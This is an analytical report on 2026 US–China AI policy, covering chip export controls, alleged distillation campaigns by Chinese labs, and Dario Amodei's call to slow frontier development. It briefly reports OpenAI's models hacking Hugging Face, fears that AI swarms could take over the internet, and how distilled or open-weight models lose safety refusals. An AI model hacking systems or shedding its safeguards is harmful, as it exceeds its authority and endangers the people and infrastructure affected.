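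Anthropic's testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025), called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China catch up. Tarun Chhabra, the company's head of national security, had earlier been one of the leaders of the American delegation in Geneva. He argued that China already had the talent and the electricity and was well behind only in compute, and he urged the government not to allow sales of chips like the H200 to China. Within a week Trump announced that he would allow them, and the January 2026 rule put his decision into effect.

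Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published on the day Xi received Trump in Beijing, adds a safety argument for export controls. It argues that in a close race, companies would feel pressure to release models without proper precautions, and governments would hesitate to regulate them. Anthropic estimates that the United States might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if it tightened its controls and stopped distillation. It thinks a large lead would also give Americans more influence over safety in China.

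The argument about time is plausible, but it depends on American companies using the extra months to make their models safer. Neither the H200 rule nor the rule on remote access requires this. A company could instead use its lead to train the next model sooner.

There is some evidence that a US lead in AI makes China more willing to talk. MacCarthy and Schonander trace the revival of official talks to April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found unknown software flaws and that it would not release the model publicly. But the United States was also ahead in 2024, when the Chinese delegates in Geneva asked about chips. A government that is behind has good reason to be suspicious of limits that would keep it behind. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in export controls, because they would leave its Chinese competitors with less compute.

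China officially objects that the United States uses "national security" as a pretext for holding back a competitor. Shine's *China to take actions to safeguard interests against US AI restrictions* reports that, after Biden published the AI Diffusion Rule, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said Washington had stretched the concept of national security and misused export controls to "maliciously suppress China". Shine's *China firmly opposes US restrictions on AI exports* reports that the Commerce Ministry called the rule a blatant violation of international trade rules. The United States has since cancelled the rule, but China's objection remains because the earlier chip controls are still in place.

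Neither ministry was referring to safety talks. But if American officials call commercial competition a security problem, a Chinese official may expect them to call it a safety problem too.

The American texts partly support this complaint. They compare the computing power of the two countries, which would be unnecessary if the only aim were to keep chips from the Chinese army. But the United States also offered to license H200s and exempted recommendation systems, which it would not have done if it were trying to stop Chinese AI altogether. It seems to want China to have a working AI industry that stays behind its own. "Suppression" is too strong a word for this, but Chinese officials are right that the aim goes beyond military security.

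Since October, it has also been harder for China to object to American export controls in principle, because its Commerce Ministry now defends export controls on AI as normal international practice and cites national security as one of its reasons. The ministry said the draft was not aimed at any country. China can still object that the American controls are much broader and do far more damage, which is true so far.

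### How much the controls have slowed China

The controls have almost certainly left China with less compute than it would otherwise have. Hindustan Times puts the American advantage in compute at seven to one. Anthropic cites a study that puts it at about 11 to one if Washington tightens its restrictions. Anthropic also cites a separate estimate that Huawei, the Chinese technology company that makes AI chips, will produce 4% as much processing performance as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

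The Huawei figure compares what two companies make. It understates the compute available to Chinese developers because it leaves out the foreign chips that Chinese companies have bought, smuggled or rented. It also does not show how much of the gap comes from the chip controls introduced in 2022, because Chinese manufacturers lack the most advanced chipmaking machines too. Only the Dutch company ASML makes those machines, and it could not sell them to China even before 2022.

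The effect on Chinese models is much less clear, but if the controls were meant to keep them far behind, they have not done so. Chinese models have improved quickly under the controls, and Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that their lag shortened between 2025 and July 2026. The Straits Times reports that Chinese start-ups made significant progress over the summer and that Alibaba plans models with five to ten trillion parameters.

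Chhabra answered such doubts by asking where the United States would be without the controls, which nobody can observe. Chinese developers may have kept up because they rented chips, distilled American models or used compute more efficiently, but the controls could still have slowed them down. The best direct evidence comes from the Chinese companies. Anthropic quotes an executive at one large cloud provider who called the effect of getting American chips "huge, really huge". However, Chinese companies that want to buy more chips have a reason to emphasise the shortage, and Chinese officials who want the controls lifted have a reason to call them useless.

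The rule on remote access should provide better evidence. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all its rented chips, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). That is the worst case, because the bureau may grant some licenses and Moonshot could find other chips. If Chinese companies get few licenses but release frontier models as often in 2027 as in 2026, it will be hard to argue that rented compute was essential to them.

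### Whether safety talks can leave the controls aside

Several Americans think the two governments can discuss safety while still fighting over chips. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official who wants tighter controls, argues that even tightening them would not "preclude co-operation with China on AI safety". MacCarthy and Schonander, who quote him with approval, want the talks to leave out export controls and China's access to American models. They also reject any bargain in which China would restrict its open-weight models in return for better chips.

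McGuire hopes the talks will produce agreements that put some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on America's. MacCarthy and Schonander instead want the two sides to exchange testing methods and safety techniques without making concessions, and they warn against using the talks to limit Chinese capabilities. Their approach is easier to separate from the dispute over chips. Under McGuire's proposal, the US would seek limits on Chinese AI in the talks while restricting China's access to chips elsewhere, and a Chinese negotiator could reasonably treat the two as one policy.

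In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, thinks the main obstacles to cooperation are political. Xiao asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue. This request is much smaller than the Chinese delegation's in Geneva, because existing controls could stay. Xiao also criticises Beijing for calling for substantive technical talks without having publicly set out an agenda for them.

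Neither government followed this advice in the autumn. China published its draft controls about a month after the two sides had agreed to start a dialogue on AI. The United States announced the rule on remote access in November, the same month that Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, had said in The National's *China targets AI technology exports with new controls* (2026) that it was "only a matter of time" before Washington answered the Chinese draft with restrictions of its own. The American rule came soon after the draft, but it was probably not retaliation, because lawyers had been expecting it for a long time.

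Neither announcement ended the contacts. The Chinese draft appeared while the two governments were making progress on a system to notify each other of AI incidents, according to Boston 25 News' *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*. Together with the Lima statement, this is fairly good evidence that new controls do not stop the two governments from talking. It is weaker evidence that controls and cooperation can be kept separate in practice, because a notification system and a statement on nuclear weapons do not require either side to share its technology.

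Joint technical work would be harder. Anthropic gave no Chinese institution access to Mythos, and Amodei refused a request from a Chinese think tank. American and Chinese researchers might now need permission from both governments to test together how well a model finds software flaws. China's draft offers automatic licenses for joint research that uses foreign resources and for work on international standards, which might cover some safety tests. But those licenses cover only restricted technologies, and AI systems that write malicious code, which both governments say they fear, are on the banned list.

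## The dispute over distillation of American models by Chinese companies

American export controls limit the chips that a Chinese company can buy or rent. A company short of chips can still save some work through distillation, which means training its model on the answers of a better one. American developers accuse Chinese ones of distilling Claude, GPT and other closed models on a huge scale, and in 2026 the US government took up their complaint. China's government answers that distillation is normal and that Americans do it too.

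### How distillation works

Suppose a company wants its model, the "student", to get better at arithmetic with times. It asks a stronger model, the "teacher", how long a train journey from 9:40 to 11:15 takes. The teacher writes that 9:40 to 10:40 is one hour, that 35 minutes remain, and that the answer is 95 minutes. The student might have subtracted 9.40 from 11.15 as ordinary decimals and got the wrong answer.

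The company collects thousands of such answers, discards those it can tell are wrong, and trains the student on the rest. At each point in the teacher's answer, the student estimates how likely every possible next word is. Training then adjusts the student's parameters slightly to make the word the teacher wrote more likely. One example teaches very little, but after enough of them the student usually picks up the method and can handle journeys it has never seen. The teacher's written steps are more useful than the answer alone because they contain the method.

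A teacher model can also score a student model's repeated attempts at a problem, and training then makes the student more likely to produce answers like the ones that scored well. Neither method gives the student's developer a copy of the teacher's weights.

### When distillation breaks a rule

Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, and this is uncontroversial. They can also distil another company's model with that company's permission, which some open licences give to everyone.

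Distillation is a breach of contract if the customer has accepted terms that forbid it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses Chinese labs of violating the company's terms of service and its regional restrictions. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China.

It is much less certain that distillation can also be theft. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* considers two criminal charges, stealing trade secrets and gaining unauthorised access to a computer. The trade secrets charge is complicated by the fact that the developer itself sent the answers to a customer, and whether answers collected in bulk can be a trade secret is a new question. The unauthorised access charge may fit better where the customer used false credentials. The article recommends sanctions over either charge, partly because American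 courts could hardly reach defendants in China. Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, urged Congress in 2025 to make it a crime to distil a model in deliberate violation of its terms of service, presumably because he thought existing law was not clear enough.

American developers trained their own models on text from the internet, often without asking its owners. Chinese customers are still bound by their contracts, but this history also makes it harder for the developers to call distillation theft just because it involves training on other people's text.

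### From company complaints to a government advisory

The complaints became much more detailed in February 2026. According to Defense One (2026), OpenAI wrote to a House committee about "ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill frontier models". Google reported an attack that sent 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare.

On 23 February Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax held over 13 million of these, while DeepSeek, the best known of the three, held about 150,000, less than 1% of the total.

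Anthropic said it had identified the companies from internet addresses and data attached to the requests. It said it had traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers, matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and caught MiniMax while the campaign was still going on. It also said MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release, and that other companies had seen the same actors in some cases. But Anthropic published its conclusions and totals without the underlying logs, and it competes with the companies it accused.

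On 23 April Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memorandum accusing foreign entities, "principally based in China", of industrial-scale distillation. The memorandum named no companies, but TechRadar reported that the State Department had named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in a cable asking American diplomats to raise the matter with other governments. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had just advanced a bill that would create a public list of offenders and authorise sanctions on them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

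In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign yet. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) gives Anthropic's figures as 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Kratsios said that Moonshot had built an internal platform for distilling American models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table".

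The most detailed government accusation came on 8 September 2026, in a joint advisory from the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* added three companies to those Anthropic had named in February.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude, by Anthropic's count | What the three agencies allege |
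|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Used Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok to train R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Used Claude Fable 5 for Kimi K3 and GPT-4o for Kimi K2 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Used Claude and Gemini to improve M2's reasoning and coding |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | Used Claude and GPT-5 to improve coding and customer service |
| StepFun | – | Used Claude and GPT-5 models to improve Step 4's coding |
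| Z.AI | – | Took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 |

### What the agencies report and what they infer

The advisory specifies which models each company used, roughly when, and for which skills. It explains much less about how the agencies found out. They describe patterns of use but provide no account records or sample exchanges to support the accusations against each company. An intelligence agency may have good reasons to keep such material secret, but the accusations still rest largely on trust in the agencies and in the American developers who had already complained.

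Some details of the accusation are odd. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. R1 came out in early 2025, but the list includes GPT-5, released that August, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. DeepSeek later updated both of its models, which may explain part of this, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 still came out after the period the agencies give. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI lets anyone download and use. These problems do not make the main accusation false, but they suggest that somebody compiled the lists without much care.

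Moonshot could have used Fable 5's outputs to train Kimi K3, as claimed, but they probably account for only a small part of the model's training. The June export order made Fable 5 unavailable to everyone between 12 and 30 June, and Moonshot released K3 on 16 July. Moonshot must therefore have collected any Fable data either before the shutdown, when Fable was new, or in the last two weeks before K3's release. That could be enough time to collect data for the final stages of training, and MiniMax's quick switch shows how fast a lab can redirect its requests.

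The agencies' strongest claim is that distillation is the "critical core" of Chinese AI development. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. The amount they give, billions of tokens (words or parts of words), is small compared with the trillions on which developers train large models. But volume alone doesn't show whether the agencies are right, because good worked answers can matter far more than their volume suggests.

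Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, wrote that distillation could not explain away K3's performance (Uren, 2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*). His view is more persuasive because OpenAI is one of the companies complaining about distillation. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, also thinks that people overstate the effect of distillation and that it is becoming less important as training methods change. Even if distillation offsets half of the lead America should get from its chips, as the Institute for Progress estimates, Chinese labs would still have to do a great deal of work of their own.

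The agencies also dispute DeepSeek's training cost figure of $5.6 million because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. The figure is incomplete, but the agencies do not estimate what the data was worth.

The agencies write only that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that they present no direct evidence of state direction. Chinese officials could have become aware of the campaigns by reading Anthropic's public accusations in February. It would matter much more if the officials had known earlier or had encouraged the companies, and the agencies do not claim that they encouraged them.

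### China's answer

A spokesperson for China's Commerce Ministry replied on 9 September that the accusations were baseless in fact and in law, but did not address them company by company. The National Law Review published a full translation of the reply. None of the six companies answered requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

The ministry had given a fuller denial in July, after the accusations about K3. It argued that Chinese models had appeared too soon after American ones for distillation to explain them, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States*, a translation from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). This argument has some force for Fable 5 and K3 but little for the older models on the agencies' lists, which had been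 available for months.

The ministry's first argument in September was that distillation is a neutral technique used worldwide. The agencies agree, and call it "legitimate and useful" in their summary. They object to customers who broke the terms of access, and the ministry responded by attacking the terms. It said that some American companies abuse their market position by writing broad geographical restrictions into their user agreements, and that the advisory seemed to endorse those restrictions. Anthropic is not obliged to sell to Chinese companies, though they may well think it unfair that they can't buy Claude at any price. Unfair terms would also be a poor defence for a customer who allegedly agreed to them under a false name.

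The ministry also said that American companies "extensively distill Chinese models" and admit it in their own development reports. It did not name any companies or reports. In July it had qualified the claim with "as we understand it". The claim is probably true of some companies, because Chinese open-weight models are free to download and an American developer who trains on their answers has little reason to hide it.

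That does not mean Washington applies a double standard, because Moonshot and Alibaba publish weights for others to use, while Anthropic forbids its customers to distill its models, as it says the two companies did. A closer parallel is an American company distilling a closed American model. Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that xAI had trained its models on OpenAI's output, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. He made the admission in his own lawsuit against OpenAI, whereas three security agencies issued a public warning about the Chinese companies. The ministry's complaint is fair in this case, though American officials would reply that xAI will not pass what it learns to the Chinese army.

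The ministry also argued that the security agencies were serving "individual companies and capital". The advisory does help American AI companies, several of which had asked for government action. The agencies describe the harm mainly as a threat to "U.S. technological leadership", which is hard to separate from those companies' profits. The US also has a military interest in limiting distillation. Just Security cites research that found dozens of Chinese army contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models, though the contracts do not show that the army gained anything from distillation in particular.

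The ministry also accused Washington of using the issue to protect a monopoly on computing power and data, and threatened unspecified "countermeasures" if the United States acted against Chinese companies. Just Security expects that China's strongest option would be to restrict exports of critical minerals, since American AI companies have little business in China to lose.

### Whether distilled models lose their safeguards

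American complaints about distillation are partly about money. In its June letter to lawmakers, Anthropic wrote that the practice turned "hundreds of billions of dollars" of American investment into a subsidy for competitors. But the company has also made a safety argument from the beginning. In February it wrote that illicitly distilled models "lack necessary safeguards", such as those that stop people from using Claude to develop biological weapons.

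The White House memorandum in April contained a similar claim. Kratsios added that distillation could remove the guardrails that keep a model "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking", as quoted in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A guardrail against political bias has little to do with biological weapons, so a Chinese reader could reasonably conclude that "safeguards" had come to mean whatever Washington wanted to protect.

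The safety argument has a plausible mechanism. Some of Claude's protection comes from separate filters that Anthropic runs on its own service, and a model trained on Claude's answers does not include them. The rest comes from training Claude to refuse dangerous requests, and the new model learns those refusals only if its training data contains them. A lab that asks Claude a million questions about programming will collect very few refusals to help with a pathogen, so its model may become more capable without becoming more likely to refuse such requests.

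But the student's developer can add its own safety training, as it would have to do for a model built without distillation. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude write inoffensive answers to questions about dissidents and Communist Party leaders, probably to teach its own models to avoid such subjects. If a lab can use a teacher's answers to make a model cautious about politics, it can presumably use them to make it cautious about weapons. Whether Chinese companies do enough safety training depends on those companies and the rules they work under, and their use of distillation does not settle it.

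There is little published evidence for the safety argument. Anthropic reported no tests of the distilled models. It stated that they lack safeguards, but two sentences later wrote only that they were "unlikely to retain" them. Just Security refers to research suggesting that distillation can weaken safety training, but gives no results. A convincing test would compare two copies of the same base model, one trained on a teacher model's answers and the other on comparable data from elsewhere, and count how often each helped with dangerous requests. Finding that a Chinese model refuses less often than Claude would not show that distillation was the cause, since its developer may have spent less effort on safety for other reasons.

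Hugging Face tried to use American frontier models to analyse a July attack in which OpenAI's models had hacked it. Their safeguards interfered because the analysis required sending them real attack commands. Hugging Face instead ran Z.AI's open-weight GLM 5.2 on its own machines and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days. By the agencies' account, Z.AI had by then distilled GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. GLM was evidently less restrictive with this material than the American services, and it was also running without any outside company's filters. The looser restrictions helped the victim in this case, but nobody has shown that distillation was the reason for them.

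The loss of safeguards through distillation may not matter much for open-weight models. Uren notes that research released in May 2026 showed users can remove these models' safeguards quickly and easily. Even if Moonshot had copied all of Claude's refusals into Kimi, someone could have removed them soon after downloading it.

A better version of the safety argument is that distillation could leave defenders less time to repair their software. Anthropic told lawmakers that distillation would help Chinese companies match the hacking ability of its Mythos Preview model sooner. If those companies then publish the weights, criminals would get that ability sooner too. How much sooner depends on how much distillation contributes to the companies' progress, and Ball and Lambert disagree with the agencies about that.

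### The effect on the September talks

The agencies published their advisory about two weeks before Xi's visit to Washington, where AI was on the agenda. Gizmodo's *U.S. Agencies Issue Stern Rebuke of China-Based AI Companies Over Alleged Distillation* described the coming talks as the probable reason for the timing. SecureWorld treats the advisory as a technical follow-up to the April memorandum, which would explain why the agencies issued it but not why they did so then. On the day the advisory appeared, Bessent told an audience in Dallas that the Chinese "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us", according to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). A spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's development of AI.

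China did not threaten to cancel the talks. The Commerce Ministry's statement rejecting the accusations noted that Trump and Xi had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and offered "constructive and professional discussions", as Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reported. The ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States imposed sanctions, which the advisory did not do. Mao Ning, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, told Washington to stop its "smears" and in the same answer asked for more cooperation. The summit went ahead, and the two governments agreed to start their dialogue. Similarly, the White House memorandum had come out in the spring, three weeks before Trump's trip to Beijing, and had not prevented an agreement there.

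The wish for good relations seems to have affected the dispute more than the dispute affected the talks. In mid-June Reuters reported that the Commerce Department was about to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on the Entity List, its trade blacklist. According to Uren, the administration held back to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

The advisory could do more damage to practical work on safety than it did to the summit. The agencies recommend that American developers secretly give suspected distillers subtly altered answers or switch them to a weaker model (Help Net Security, *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*, 2026). They want developers to warn genuine safety researchers about such changes. But a researcher in Beijing who sends an American model thousands of test questions may look much like a distiller, and if so,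 could not tell whether the answers showed the model's normal behaviour. Joint testing would need a way to tell researchers from distillers. Even Just Security, which wants DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List, would leave an exception for talks about AI safety.

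## The September 2026 call to slow AI development and the answers to it

On 12 September 2026, four days after the American agencies published their advisory on distillation, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on the whole AI industry to slow down. This reversed his position from January, when he considered a slowdown fundamentally impossible because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back (Puel, 2026, *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*).

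Neither government welcomed the proposal. Trump thought a slowdown would cost the United States its lead over China, while Chinese officials thought Amodei was trying to protect that lead.

### Amodei's two essays

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for the change. The first is that AI systems have begun to help build their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Amodei thinks this has made progress drastically faster since about the summer. The second is the July incident in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, which alarmed him. It did little damage, but he worries that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

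He is not asking companies to stop training models. He wants them to take enough time to make each model safe, and he wants outside evaluators to confirm that they have. In his view a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much. Now he believes that an extra year or two of safety work, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

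1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access, much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and would need government support.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking the problem of verification seriously.

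The third step is mainly about China. Amodei writes that "global pacing will require cooperation with China" (The Korea Times, *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China*, 2026). But China is also his reason for limiting the slowdown. He argues that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will overtake them and could then dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

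Amodei therefore wants Washington to protect the US lead. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he wants a ban on selling powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and a crackdown on smuggling and on the use of data centres abroad. He also wants action against unauthorised distillation and better security at AI companies.

His immediate hopes for an agreement with China were modest. He wanted Trump and Xi to agree to ban the use of AI to develop biological weapons, according to *Silly* (2026), from the blog A Plebe's Site. The blog ridicules the idea, arguing that nobody could detect a violation in time.

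On 30 November, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which outlines an American law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and regulate the pace of frontier AI more generally. He still wanted to coordinate with China while "holding the line on export controls".

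Anthropic also acted on its own. It delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones.

### The American answers

Trump replied the next day, during a trip to Ireland. Reporters asked whether the industry should slow down or face more regulation, and he said he wanted to keep the American lead because "whoever wins AI wins", according to Business Day's *Trump dismisses ‘very negative forces’ warning over AI risks* (2026). He conceded that "we could put guardrails" on the technology.

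Trump soon became less accommodating. In posts quoted in Business Today's *'Don't kill the Golden Goose'*, he described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China, and said the government already had tremendous power over AI companies. On 14 September he called the fears about AI "a hoax" in a phone call with Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, who was on stage at a conference. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports that Huang also dismisses the risks as overblown. A slowdown could reduce Nvidia's chip sales.

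Trump argued both that the dangers of AI are imaginary and that losing to China would be worse. The first argument, if true, leaves no reason to slow down whatever China does, but he has to show the second if the dangers are real. In September he relied mostly on the first. By November, when he told *60 Minutes* that the race with China was "worth the risk", he had moved to the second.

David Sacks, who also thinks that the United States cannot trust China or check its promises, accused Amodei on X of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect an established company from newer competitors. He also said that Anthropic feared huge legal claims if its models enabled a damaging cyberattack. Sacks wrote that if Anthropic's unreleased models were so frightening, it could slow down by itself and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission".

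Amodei's competitors were more supportive. Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft indicated agreement. Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company would also admit embedded evaluators. Altman had been discussing the need to pace development inside OpenAI for weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

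Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman also answered Trump's remark about winning by suggesting that Trump could win the Nobel Peace Prize. It was a joke, but probably a better approach to Trump than another warning, because Altman gave him a personal reason to want a deal without asking him to admit he had been wrong about the dangers.

### The Chinese answers

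Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said on 14 September that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. He wanted all parties to work together. In the remarks The Korea Times quotes, he neither accepted nor rejected a slowdown.

Stan writes that the Commerce Ministry took the essay as more evidence of an American drive for "technological hegemony", and criticizes it for treating one executive's personal post as official American policy. The criticism is fair regarding the slowdown, which Trump had already rejected. It is less fair regarding the measures against China, because Washington was already restricting chips and threatening sanctions over distillation. Amodei also cites Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent when he warns that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger.

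The state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Its two main accusations, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026), were that Amodei wanted to curb China's AI development and to exclude China from global AI governance. Amodei says openly that he wants to curb China's development, but he does not propose to exclude China from governance, since his third step is to seek an agreement with it.

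The phrase "Cold War playbook" appeared in the Western press before Chinese propaganda used it. In June, the technology site The Decoder ran the headline *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* about an earlier essay by Amodei.

*Global Times* also interviewed three Chinese researchers, whose comments Stan summarises. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, objected that Amodei wanted China's cooperation on pace while trying to take away its chips, computing power and models. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, who works on robotics in Shenzhen, argued that once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure". This argument helps explain why a ministry answered a blog post.

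Some Western readers also thought that Amodei had made agreement harder. In *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter to The Straits Times, Falcucci grants that the case for export controls may be sound but considers it unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after such hostile descriptions. Falcucci would start from what both countries stand to lose. The wording may have been unhelpful, but the two governments still agreed to start a dialogue later that month.

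### Who would have to move first

Amodei writes that his three steps need not happen strictly in order, and he wants talks with China and export controls at the same time. In practice the controls would probably come first, because Washington can tighten them alone but needs China's consent for an agreement.

He wants a larger lead because the current one is too short for the extra year or two of safety work he hopes for. He would let American companies slow down only by as much as they lead, and most estimates put that lead at between four and nine months. Even if it is nine months, slowing down by that much while Chinese companies do not slow down at all would eliminate the lead and give safety researchers less than an extra year. The lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes to secure would be just enough.

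The arithmetic may be too pessimistic. ChinaTalk argues that Chinese companies learn from American models and might slow down too if American companies released fewer. If they would not, the only way to get more time without losing the lead is for China to slow down deliberately. The Toda Peace Institute had criticised Amodei's June essay for leaving risks of this size to a coalition of democracies. In his September essay, Amodei at least recognises that such a coalition is not enough.

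But the measures that widen the American lead also make a joint slowdown less attractive to China. If both countries slow down equally, the gap stays the same. China might accept that if it were a few months behind, but much less readily if it were two years behind, especially if American controls had caused the delay. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not agree to a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should use "the threat of throttling" to get a mutual one. The threat works only if Washington would withdraw it once China agreed, and Amodei's promise to maintain export controls does not suggest that he would support withdrawing it.

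A large American lead could also be dangerous. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, cites a 2025 report that warned that if Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to human-level AI, they might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American projects before it was too late. This is speculation, like the similar scenario in the Cairo Review. But if the warning is right, the United States could not count on building a lead and then using it for safety work, because China might act while the lead was growing.

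Chinese critics want equal treatment before any slowdown, which could mean several things. If it means free access to American chips, the American lead would probably shrink, and by Amodei's own rule American companies would then have less time to spend on safety. Yuyuantantian, the account linked to Chinese state media, instead asked Washington to show first that its safety rules bind American companies. Amodei also wants binding rules, which puts him closer to Yuyuantantian than to the White House on this point. The law he outlined in November would restrict Anthropic and its American competitors without sending China any chips.

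Trump is therefore the main obstacle to that first move. He will not slow down while the United States leads, and he is unlikely to agree to do so if it falls behind. His refusal also hinders the second step, because American companies need government support for some kinds of coordination. Chinese officials have little reason to restrain their own companies while Trump calls the danger a hoax, and he can cite China's failure to offer any restraint as a reason to go ahead.

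Both governments could still prepare for a slowdown without committing to one. In July more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked Washington to build the capacity to control the pace of automated AI research through international coordination. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends using the official dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying them. Doing this would not require either country to give up its lead or its hope of catching up.

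### Does self-interest discredit the proposal?

There is good reason to suspect Amodei's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic is leading the AI race and was preparing to sell shares to the public while telling investors about a $30 trillion market. If every company slowed down equally, the leader would tend to keep its lead. Amodei himself says in favor of coordinated pacing that it would not require companies to sacrifice "commercial advantage".

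That does not make Amodei's argument wrong, since OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face whether or not Anthropic profits from people knowing it. His motives matter more for his forecast that a swarm could take over the internet within six to 12 months. He calls this a worry and does not base it on a calculation, so readers have to rely partly on his judgement of systems that only the companies can examine.

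Another worried insider, Jacob Coxon, resigned as a researcher at Anthropic that same week and said that people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His warning is harder to dismiss as a commercial tactic because he had left the company.

The accusations from Washington also contradict each other. Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for rules that would bankrupt them, while Sacks thought the rules would protect them from competition. Sacks's point about lawsuits supports the case for caution, because Anthropic would face huge claims only if its models could help someone do serious damage.

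The charge of regulatory capture does not fit Anthropic's earlier proposals very well. According to The Decoder, the rules the company suggested in June would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either have more than $500 million in AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Most start-ups would be exempt. The charge is stronger against a limit on the speed of progress, which could stop a fast-growing competitor from catching up with Anthropic.

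A better test of Amodei's sincerity is what Anthropic has given up. Puel calls its September commitment the first unilateral one by an AI laboratory, but a modest one. In a summary of *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects that embedded evaluators are much weaker than the bank supervisors Amodei compares them to, because governments can punish a bank that ignores its supervisors. Karpf also observes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share sale. Altman, by contrast, said OpenAI would wait until 2027 to sell shares while it focused on safety.

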